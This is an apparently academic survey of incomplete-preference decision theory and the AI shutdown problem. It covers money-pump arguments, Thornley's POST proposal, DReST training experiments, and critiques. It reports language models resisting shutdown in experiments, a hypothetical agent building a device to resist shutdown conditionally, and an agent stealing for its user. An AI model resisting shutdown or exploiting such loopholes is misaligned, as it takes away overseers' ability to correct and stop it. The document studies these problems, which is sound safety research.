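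The policy also doesn't stop an agent from missing a gain by refusing a trade. If the committee holds mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap anchovy for pepperoni, refusing the first swap leaves it with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley therefore gave a broader rule called Caprice. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

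Under Caprice, the committee rejects the plan to keep mushroom because it could end up with pepperoni. It has to accept anchovy and may then stop or go on. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent rejects paying for the egg because it could have the egg for free. Neither agent needs a contract, and both keep their preferential gaps.

### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Caprice requires an agent to look ahead, which Wentworth and Lorell's traders don't do. Thornley answers that if the agent knows pepperoni is coming, it can plan for it. If it doesn't know, he argues, it may miss the pepperoni but will never find out that it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

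That is a good reply to the claim that capable agents will fill their own gaps, but it doesn't cover a designer or training process that can see losses the agent can't. Thornley grants that such a designer might complete the agent's preferences, but points out that people who want an agent with gaps could choose not to. Training may be harder to control than that suggests, and in 2023 he was still unsure whether training would be an obstacle.

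He also argues that filling a gap need not help the designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B without knowing that one of them leads to something better. In half of cases, the agent can later swap B for A+, and in the other half it can swap A for B+. If it chooses A with probability p, it passes up a better version of what it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. Fixing its choice in advance therefore doesn't change how often this happens.

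But this leaves out some of what a designer would care about. If the agent picks at random and refuses all later swaps, it gets A half the time and B half the time. An agent that ranked A+ above B and B above A would get A+ in the first kind of case and B in the second. An even chance of A+ or B looks better than an even chance of A or B, so this example doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

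Wentworth raised a different objection, that a far-sighted agent may still not know which offers it will get. He suspected that small decision trees make preferential gaps look safer than they are, because they assign zero probability to most possible trades. Thornley replied that the agent can treat a swap as a lottery over what it would do afterward.

In the pizza example, suppose the committee holds mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. If it swaps, it has probability q of then being offered pepperoni, which it plans to accept. If it refuses, it will get no more offers. Swapping has an expected utility of 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q for David and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q for John, while keeping mushroom gives them 1 and 2. David always expects to gain from swapping. John does too if q is above one half, so the committee should then swap. If q is below one half, the members disagree, so the committee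 has a preferential gap between swapping and keeping mushroom, and neither choice is dominated.

Uncertainty about offers doesn't by itself force an agent with preferential gaps into a loss. But the agent has to evaluate whole plans, including the plan to take pepperoni later even though it doesn't prefer pepperoni to anchovy.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned this approach into a set of theorems. The theorems cover chance events and require preferences to be Suzumura consistent but not necessarily transitive. An agent counts as invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen.

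The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley had proposed. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any option that it ranks equal to one already eliminated. Bradley's teacher, for example, ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but has no view about Ann and Carol. Maximality permits the teacher to choose either Ann or Carol, but Strong Maximality permits only Ann, because the teacher ranks Carol equal to Bob, who has been eliminated. If preferences are transitive, the two rules permit the same options.

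Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans. At any stage, the agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available; and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy earlier on.

In the money pump for gaps, an agent that has swapped A for B can keep B or take A−. The first condition allows both, since A is no longer available and the agent has no preference between B and A−. The second condition rules out A−, because it was not acceptable at the start, whereas B was. This condition only narrows the set of plans that the first allows, so the agent never has to act against a preference.

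Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should carry out a plan over time, so Petersen considers three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it chooses | Result with Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at every stage | Reaches only strongly maximal outcomes if there are no chance events. With chance events, its judgements of plans stay consistent over time, provided that the chances don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
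| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backward | Has the same guarantees, even if the chances do depend on its later plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | Never carries out a plan that was inferior at the start, by definition |

The results with chance events also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same as it learns. When there is no uncertainty, even a completely short-sighted agent that uses ordinary Strong Maximality can't be forced into a sure loss, but it can still take one because its preferences may permit each step.

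Strong Maximality alone isn't enough for a sophisticated agent, because when such an agent works backward and reaches a preferential gap, it can't predict which option it will choose. Petersen borrows a procedure from Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into several versions, one for each choice it might make, and picks its favourite solution. But an option the agent discards at a late stage may be the reason for rejecting an earlier one.

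Suppose a teacher can either give a prize to Carol or move to a second stage and choose between Ann and Bob. Working backward, the teacher would pick Ann at the second stage, so the first stage looks like a choice between Carol and Ann. The teacher has no view about which of them is better, so may give Carol the prize. Among all three pupils, however, only Ann is strongly maximal. Carol is not, because she is no better than Bob, but the first-stage comparison leaves Bob out. Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this mistake because it also requires a plan to have been acceptable when every option was available.

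These results rebut the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies. An agent that doesn't know one path leads to something better may still take the other and regret it, but an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake.

### Whether the gaps survive

An agent that follows such a rule might avoid losses only by gradually acquiring complete preferences, because each time it turns something down, the rule restricts what it may choose later. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

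He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it didn't prefer the hay when it started and could equally have gone to the water. On this view, a plan may determine everything the agent does next without showing that the agent has acquired a preference, because the agent could have chosen another acceptable plan.

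The argument is harder to apply when the agent discovers options that it had never considered. Suppose it turns down A for B and then learns that it can swap B for A−. An extended version of the rule makes it keep B, although it has no preference between the two and no plan that covered this situation. Here the rule really does narrow its choices. Petersen proves two limits on how far this can go:

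- If the decision tree grows but contains no new outcomes, the agent's choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stays as arbitrary as before.
- If new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are comparability classes. These are groups of outcomes that the agent can rank within each group but not between groups.

If every outcome is a version of either the egg or the album, for instance, there are two classes. The agent may lose the freedom to choose a worse egg, but it can still choose between the best egg and the best album.

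The second limit relies on preferences dividing neatly into classes, and many don't. As a committee, John and David can compare anchovy with sausage and sausage with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom. The assumption also fails if the agent considers one outcome better or worse than all the others and has a preferential gap anywhere among those others. Petersen's proofs about newly discovered options also leave out chance events, though he expects including them would make little difference.

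Wentworth thought that these results avoided the problem only by definition. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. It still settles on preferences, even if no one knows in advance which ones. If the purpose of the gaps is to make an agent safe to shut down, what the agent does matters more than what it was once permitted to do.

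Petersen replied that a complete ranking gives wrong predictions across different decisions. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B that survives small improvements to either, such as A+ or B+. It chooses first between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both things it picks. He argues that the rule excludes only one of the four possible results, A with B, because the agent could have had A+ and B+ instead. The agent may therefore end up with B+ and B. A model that treats A and B+ as equal would wrongly rule this out, because B is worse than B+ and would therefore be worse than both A and A+.

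That shows that no single ranking predicts everything the agent might do, but each of the three permitted results fits some complete ranking. For example, an agent that ranked both versions of B above both versions of A would end up with B+ and B. Only the excluded result fits no ranking. It would require A to be at least as good as B+, and B to be at least as good as A+, which together would put A above A+.

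A similar result holds for gambles. Suppose an agent compares plans by a finite set of utility functions and can choose at random among finitely many plans. If no plan or mixture of plans is at least as good as the agent's plan on every function and better on at least one, the agent's plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. For example, the pizza contract maximises a sum in which David's utility has twice the weight of John's. With those weights, pepperoni and anchovy are equally good.

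Wentworth is right about how an agent behaves while it carries out a single plan that covers everything. But Petersen is right that nothing fixes the weights beforehand, and that the same agent could adopt different weights if it started again. Wentworth's point probably matters more for predicting one long deployment, while a model that includes the gaps would better predict the agent's choices over many separate deployments.

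Another critic asked why anyone would end up with such an agent. If a developer can build an agent with gaps that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, it should be at least as easy to build an equally capable agent that has complete preferences and doesn't need the rule, since the developer only has to add a tie-breaker. The second agent also seems simpler, because it can ignore the options it turned down earlier.

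This argument doesn't show that the first agent loses anything, and developers sometimes have good reasons to build the more complicated of two agents. The argument is more persuasive as a forecast about agents that nobody designed to have gaps. If filling a gap saves memory or computation without making an agent less capable, training might fill it for that reason alone.

The agent may not resist having its preferences completed either. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps is indifferent to this change, because the completed version would never do anything that the original dispreferred. In 2023 he was still looking for a way to avoid this problem. But he pointed out that following the rule completes an agent's preferences only once it has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

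### Gaps and gambles

The replies to Wentworth and Lorell mostly assume that an agent with gaps can compare gambles sensibly. Philosophers had been arguing about how it should do so since Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discussed preferences that are insensitive to mild sweetening. The puzzle that came out of this work is known as opaque sweetening. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two closed boxes whose contents depend on a coin toss, and uses it as a starting point for an impossibility result about decision theories for such agents. With the egg and the album, the choice looks like this:

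| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened box | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

Both boxes offer an even chance of an egg or an album, and the sweetened box adds a dollar either way, which seems an excellent reason to take it. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between an egg and an album with a dollar, and if it landed tails, the choice is between an album and an egg with a dollar. The agent has no preference in either case, so it can be certain that it wouldn't prefer the sweetened box if it knew how the coin had landed.

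Two principles give different answers:

- Stochastic dominance: an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, however high it sets its standard, the first is at least as likely to meet that standard, and for some standard it is more likely.
- Statewise maximality: an agent may lack a preference for one gamble over another if it may lack a preference between their outcomes however things turn out.

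Stochastic dominance requires a preference for the sweetened box, but statewise maximality doesn't. Bales and colleagues defended a principle similar to statewise maximality in 2014. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argued that stochastic dominance applies even when some outcomes can't be compared.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue in favour of the sweetened box. They start from the idea that an agent may adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information, but this can't hold for every attitude. Suppose one bet pays an egg and a dollar if a coin lands heads and only an egg if it lands tails, and another does the reverse. Before the toss, an agent should be indifferent between the bets, even though it knows it would prefer one of them if it knew the result. Anyone who relies on the idea therefore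 has to explain why it applies when an agent knows it would have no preference with full information, but not when it knows it would not be indifferent.

Another defence of the plain box says that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, so an agent should ignore any state in which it prefers neither outcome. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Here each state has a probability of one third, and Egg+ is the egg with a dollar:

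| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Egg+ | Album | Egg |
| Gamble 2 | Egg | Egg+ | Album |
| Gamble 3 | Album | Egg | Egg+ |

Gamble 1 gives a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. If it ignores those states, it prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, it prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1. If an agent with preferential gaps reasoned this way, it would be vulnerable to a forcing money pump for cycles, even though its preferences between sure outcomes contain no cycle.

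Francis and Gustafsson think an agent should look at the considerations behind its preferences instead. In their example, a person can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. Two boxes each give an equal chance of either career, so they offer the same prospect of fulfilment, but one pays a dollar more. The person has a reason to take that box and no reason against it, even though the dollar wouldn't settle a direct choice between the two careers.

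They also offer a positive argument, which uses the idea of coin-flip indifference. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't care whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails or the reverse. Suppose this is true of X and Y, and also of Y and Z. Then consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Z | Y |
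| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | Y | X |
| Gamble 4 | Z | X | Y |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping X with Y or Y with Z between two states. Under the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles give the same outcome, so it must be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only by swapping X with Z, so the agent is also coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

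The argument then introduces an outcome that is worse than both the egg and the album in every way, such as being poisoned. The egg is clearly better than poison, so the two are comparable, and the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between them. The same goes for poison and the album. It follows that the agent is coin-flip indifferent between the egg and the album, meaning it doesn't matter to the agent which side of the coin gives which prize. The plain box is therefore exactly as good as a plain box with its prizes reversed. The sweetened box beats this reversed box by a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by transitivity it also beats the plain box.

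Someone could resist this argument by giving up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, and Bradley doubts that agents with gaps must satisfy transitivity. But those are large concessions to make to avoid taking a free dollar. Francis and Gustafsson's conclusion also fits the earlier representation of incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. Each box gives an even chance of the egg or the album. With the utilities used earlier for those prizes, the sweetened box has an expected utility of 8 on both functions, and the plain box has 7.

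The pizza contract involves the same dispute. If the offers are mushroom, anchovy and cheese, in that order, John and David end up with mushroom under the vetoes and anchovy under the contract. If the offers are anchovy, pepperoni and cheese, they end up with anchovy under the vetoes, and with pepperoni under the contract if David has given up his veto. As a committee, they don't prefer the contract's result in either case. The same is true of every other series of offers, because the contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni within a single series. It only makes mushroom less likely overall and pepperoni more likely.

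A committee that accepts statewise maximality can therefore keep its vetoes and deny that it is losing anything. One that accepts stochastic dominance has to prefer the contract, or some other plan that isn't dominated. Petersen's rule leads to the same result if the committee knows the chances of each offer, because under uncertainty the rule compares plans by their expected utility on every function. The committee then loses nothing it values, but an agent with a complete ranking could have chosen the same plan.

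## Agents designed to have preferential gaps, 2023 to 2026

Even if preferential gaps do not disadvantage an agent, as *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues, designers still need a reason to want them. The main reason researchers give is that gaps could keep an agent from interfering with its own shutdown. An agent that ranks all its possible futures will usually prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown, and a capable agent may act on that preference. An agent with a preferential gap between the two might not try to influence when it is shut down.

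### The shutdown theorem

*The shutdown problem* looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its first theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. With invented numbers, the chance of a press might be 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent the press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. The theorem has six assumptions:

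- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses this to evaluate its present options.
- Indifference to attempted manipulation: the agent may care whether the button ends up pressed, but not whether it tampered with the button.
- Indifference to shifts between equals: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
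- Transitivity.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The three actions differ only in how likely they make each prospect, so an agent that prefers the unpressed prospect chooses the action that makes it 90 per cent likely.

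Completeness isn't one of the six assumptions. An agent with no preference between the two prospects can satisfy them all, and the theorem doesn't predict what it will do. But a second theorem shows that completeness makes this lack of preference rare. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown, and for each shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. This gives 36 pairs of one early and one late outcome. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference and so a reason to tamper with the button.

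A third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes tamper even though it takes time and energy. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow, so it prefers 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow to 6 today and 5 tomorrow. If it ranks 6 today and 5 tomorrow at least as high as 6 today followed by shutdown, transitivity makes it prefer 5 today and 8 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to keep running. If it prefers the shutdown instead, a similar argument shows that it will give something up to get shut down. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases holds.

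### Preferences only between histories of the same length

An agent can escape these results only by violating at least one of their assumptions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

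Suppose an agent makes one or two paperclips before an early or a late shutdown, and prefers more paperclips. The last column shows an agent with a complete ranking that is indifferent to length wherever it can be:

| Pair | POST agent | Agent with a complete ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Early with 2, early with 1 | Prefers 2 | Prefers 2 |
| Late with 2, late with 1 | Prefers 2 | Prefers 2 |
| Early with 1, late with 1 | No preference | Indifferent |
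| Early with 2, late with 2 | No preference | Indifferent |
| Early with 1, late with 2 | No preference | Prefers late |
| Early with 2, late with 1 | No preference | Prefers early |

The POST agent has no preference between one paperclip with an early shutdown and either of the late histories, although it prefers one late history to the other. By the sweetening test, this means the agent has a preferential gap. If it were instead indifferent between the early shutdown and each late history, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two late histories. The agent in the last column would resist an early shutdown to gain one more paperclip.

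The gap is also much wider than the one between the egg and the album. Most people would prefer the egg if enough money came with it, but no number of paperclips would make a POST agent prefer the longer history.

Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed adding a correction to an agent's utility that changes with circumstances, so that the agent is always indifferent between shutting down and carrying on. Thornley objects that such an agent behaves as if it were certain never to be shut down. It has no reason to keep the shutdown button working, and it makes long-term investments even when it will probably shut down before they yield returns.

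POST is meant as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. That aversion is hard to specify, because an agent that avoids shutdown by pleasing its user is doing its job, while one that avoids it by manipulating its user is resisting. POST doesn't require the agent to understand this distinction, and it should work even if the agent cares only about paperclips.

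### From gaps to leaving the button alone

Thornley argues that real choices are between lotteries, because whatever a competent agent does, it will think there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. POST alone doesn't determine how the agent chooses between such lotteries. So even if lacking a preference means choosing at random, it doesn't follow that a POST agent is likely to resist shutdown half the time.

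Thornley adds a principle: if an agent has no preference between several prospects, it prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them. Suppose a shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

In Thornley's main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

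| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A POST agent would allow it. Whenever shutdown comes, resisting leaves the agent with one paperclip fewer than allowing. The agent gains only a greater chance of a longer history, which it doesn't prefer, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. His proof also requires the agent to lack a preference between lotteries that have no history lengths in common, as it does between single histories of different lengths. He derives this from POST and three further conditions, including acyclicity.

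He expects training to instil the principle about paying. If a user doesn't care which of two identical coffees a robot brings, training will discourage the robot from bribing the barista for a particular one. The argument is less convincing for shutdown times. Users often prefer a longer run that gets more done, so ordinary training might reward an agent for giving something up to extend it.

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up what an option is worth at each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely the option makes each time. The first option totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second totals 0 +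 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

This rule ranks any two lotteries that give some chance to the same finite set of lengths. The agent's preferences are therefore complete over the choices Thornley expects it to face in deployment, and its gaps appear only in the simpler choices used in training. The agent still isn't an expected utility maximiser, because it violates independence.

That violation creates a loophole. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether its last day of work would earn $3 or nothing. It can build a device beforehand that resists shutdown only if the news is good. Good news then becomes more common among the cases where shutdown comes late, which raises their average. In one of Thornley's examples, that average rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the average for early shutdown stays at $2. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours building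 the device at any price up to about 42 cents.

Thornley expects such commitments to take significant resources, and thinks an agent that makes them will choose the way that uses the fewest, which people are likely to notice. He also thinks an agent might block its off switch by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it because that was the most convenient site, but that having several separate switches would make it unlikely to block them all. These precautions are reasonable, but they rely on the designers rather than on the agent's preferences.

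### A reward for choosing at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to choose at random. If the agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy that makes a fixed choice in each situation is at least as good as any other. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore use a reward called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". Thornley and colleagues had already used it for their coin-collecting agents, which couldn't tell one run in a series from another. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns:

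reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one. k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose.

Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring long runs just because they offer more valuable coins. Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach one worth 4. Then m is 2 for the short run and 4 for the long one. Before discounting, the agent earns 1 for taking the best coin at either length, but only 0.5 for taking the smaller coin in a long run.

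The exponent compares how often the agent has already chosen this length with how often it would have done so by dividing its runs evenly. Choosing a length too often reduces the reward, and choosing a neglected one increases it. With two lengths, two runs and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin earns:

| Lengths chosen | First run | Second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length twice | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
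| One of each | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

An agent with a memory would alternate between the two run lengths. An agent without a memory has to choose the long run with the same probability p each time, so it gets one run of each length with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, which gives an average total of 2.001, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the long run.

The original gridworld study proved a general version of this result. In any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward must choose evenly between the available lengths and collect as much as possible at each.

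### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues trained agents with a simple learning algorithm, and the agents learned to choose both lengths and collect the coins. But each agent trained on only one gridworld, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds of up to five squares by five, and tested them on 200 others. These totals include rotated and reflected copies, but no copy of a test layout appeared in training. The comparison agents received an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins they collected. The study used two measures:

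- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.81 for a 75–25 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

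The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these test results, averaged over five training runs with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

On gridworlds not seen in training, DReST agents were 11 per cent more useful than ordinary agents when trained with PPO and 17 per cent more useful when trained with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting.

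However, higher usefulness doesn't necessarily mean more coins. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown can collect 4 per run, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. Both score 1 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of "usefulness", but rewarding expected coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

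### Experiments with language models

The first results on language models overstated the models' neutrality. The April 2026 version of the study reported a neutrality of 0.96, and an intermediate version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported 1.00 for two models. The researchers then found that these high scores were partly due to the order in which they listed the options. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and having the models reason briefly before answering.

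In the new experiments, each prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and offers a choice of shutdown times. For example, a model might deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3 if it shuts down after 50,000 steps, and one that scores 9 or 7 if it shuts down after 100,000. A POST agent would choose at random between the 5 and the 9. After training on 2,048 prompts, the models had these neutrality scores on 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task:

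| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

Usefulness was at least 0.99 throughout, so the models almost always chose the better work for the shutdown time they picked. The neutrality scores are also closer to the maximum than they look, because the researchers calculated each prompt's score from eight answers, and a model that made a 50-50 random choice for every answer would average only about 0.90.

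A harder test offered the models lotteries, which they hadn't seen in training. In one prompt, the model has a 65 per cent chance of shutting down early and delivering work that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of shutting down late and delivering work that scores 9. It can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but this lowers both scores by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent wouldn't write it.

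Models trained with DReST gave something up to influence shutdown in a smaller share of their answers than models trained on an ordinary reward. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought only a small gain. The DReST-trained models also did this less often than the untrained models.

This is the most direct evidence that choosing randomly between run lengths in training can make a model less willing to give something up for a longer run. But the effect was much less uniform than Thornley's proof would suggest, since the proof implies that a neutral agent never makes that trade, however much it stands to gain. The models were also choosing in written scenarios and didn't do the work or face the shutdown they chose, so these results are open to Wang and colleagues' objection about hypothetical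 choices.

### Does the theorem support fears of catastrophe?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the first shutdown theorem but argues it doesn't show that people would struggle to stop an agent from causing a catastrophe. The theorem is about an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down, and a request could change them in two ways.

If people urgently ask an agent to stop, continuing is probably more dangerous than the agent had thought, and an agent that wants to avoid disaster may then prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes may also be indifferent to touching a button in general, but not to doing so against an explicit request. It would then violate the assumption of indifference to attempted manipulation. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

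Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad points out that the experiment used a single kind of task, in which nothing terrible would happen if a model carried on.

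*The shutdown problem* anticipates part of this argument. It argues that developers probably couldn't train an aversion to tampering strong and general enough to rely on, partly because "tampering" is a complicated idea. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being that indifferent to people.

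Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish a risk of catastrophe without further assumptions about what agents will prefer. But a backup can be worth having even if developers will probably never need it, provided its drawbacks aren't too great.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad thinks neutrality has a serious drawback. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that there is no point in paying taxes because you will wish you had kept the money whether or not you are jailed. That person overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can within a run of any given length but ignores its power to get a longer one. It still chooses at random between a short run and a long one even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins.

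Thornley had answered a similar objection in a note about paying someone $10 to protect a car. Refusing to pay is foolish because the owner would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

That defends the agent's rationality, but the user may still lose out. Thornley gives a striking example himself, in which an agent can earn money for its user by working or stealing:

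| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% chance) | $101 (99%) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99%) | $102 (1%) | $3 |

Stealing earns the neutral agent a dollar more no matter when it is shut down, so it steals, even though this will almost certainly get it shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to care about the law. This works if the first theft does little harm, but it is less reassuring if the agent does lasting damage before anyone stops it.

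How much an agent loses by not trying to extend its own run will vary with its job. It loses little if people decide how long it runs. But an agent that has to keep its users' approval for months needs some other reason to avoid short-term gains that would get it shut down, and its designers have to put that reason into its preferences.

### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes to solve the shutdown problem by giving up continuity instead. Benavoli and colleagues also reject completeness, but their argument against it concerns forced choices. Their shutdown argument starts from the same experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence over the user's, but most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction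 to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

Their analysis begins with a robot whose utility is the value of its task plus a separate value for shutting down or staying on. If the second value is fixed, the robot will favour shutting down or staying on whatever people tell it. That value therefore has to depend on the instruction, so that the robot gets more from obeying than from disobeying when the task value is equal. Even then, any finite value for obeying can be too small. If obeying is worth 100 and evading shutdown lets the robot finish a task worth 150, it will evade shutdown.

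Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority. The robot first compares options by how well they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This ranking can be complete and transitive, but it violates continuity, because the robot would rather obey and leave the task unfinished than accept even a tiny chance of evading shutdown to finish it.

Lexical priority avoids some of the drawbacks of neutrality, because the robot can prefer a longer run until someone tells it to stop. But a robot that follows the rule strictly would abandon any task, however valuable, to reduce the risk of accidentally evading shutdown from one in a million to one in two million.

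It also has to recognise what counts as evasion, a requirement POST was designed to avoid. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference is hard to learn from people's choices when it depends on the instruction. A robot that talks people out of giving the instruction hasn't disobeyed it, so designers would have to count that as evasion too.

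## Whether language models' choices are complete and transitive, 2023 to 2026

Cullen and colleagues had to train language models to mix between shorter and longer runs, because models without this training mostly favoured one or the other. Other researchers have asked whether the preferences that models pick up in ordinary training fit together into a single ranking. According to the coherence argument, they will, and more so as models become more capable. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about transitivity, much of it conflicting, but very little about completeness, because the usual experiment forces the model to choose.

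### From paired choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set the pattern for most of this work. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The procedure has four steps:

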